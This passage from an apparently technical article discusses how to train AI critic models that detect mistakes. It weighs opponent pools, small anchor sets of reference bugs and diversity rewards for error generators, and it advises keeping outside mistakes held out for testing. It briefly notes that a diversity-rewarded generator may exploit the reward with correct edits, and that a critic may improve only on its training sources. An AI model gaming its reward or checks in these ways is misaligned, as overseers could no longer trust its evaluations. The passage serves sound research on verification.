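| The critic increasingly flags ordinary correct work | More original data |

An opponent pool takes the least work if the system already saves its errors, since it requires no new labels. But if the critic never learned to catch a kind of real mistake, the pool probably contains few examples of it, and anchor data are a better choice. The anchor set can be small. Choi and colleagues saw improvement with as few as 50 reference bugs, although larger sets worked better. In mathematics, labelling even 50 steps would take more than 13 hours at the pace of the *Hard2Verify* experts, and not all of those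 steps would contain mistakes.

A diversity reward makes most sense when outside mistakes are scarce or when developers want to find errors that nobody has collected yet. It needs a strict validity check, because a generator rewarded for diversity may produce unusual edits that are correct. Developers should also keep some outside mistakes for testing only, preferably from a source that contributes nothing to training. Otherwise, a critic could improve on its anchors, as ASP did on its four sources, and developers would have little evidence of whether it had also improved on other mistakes.
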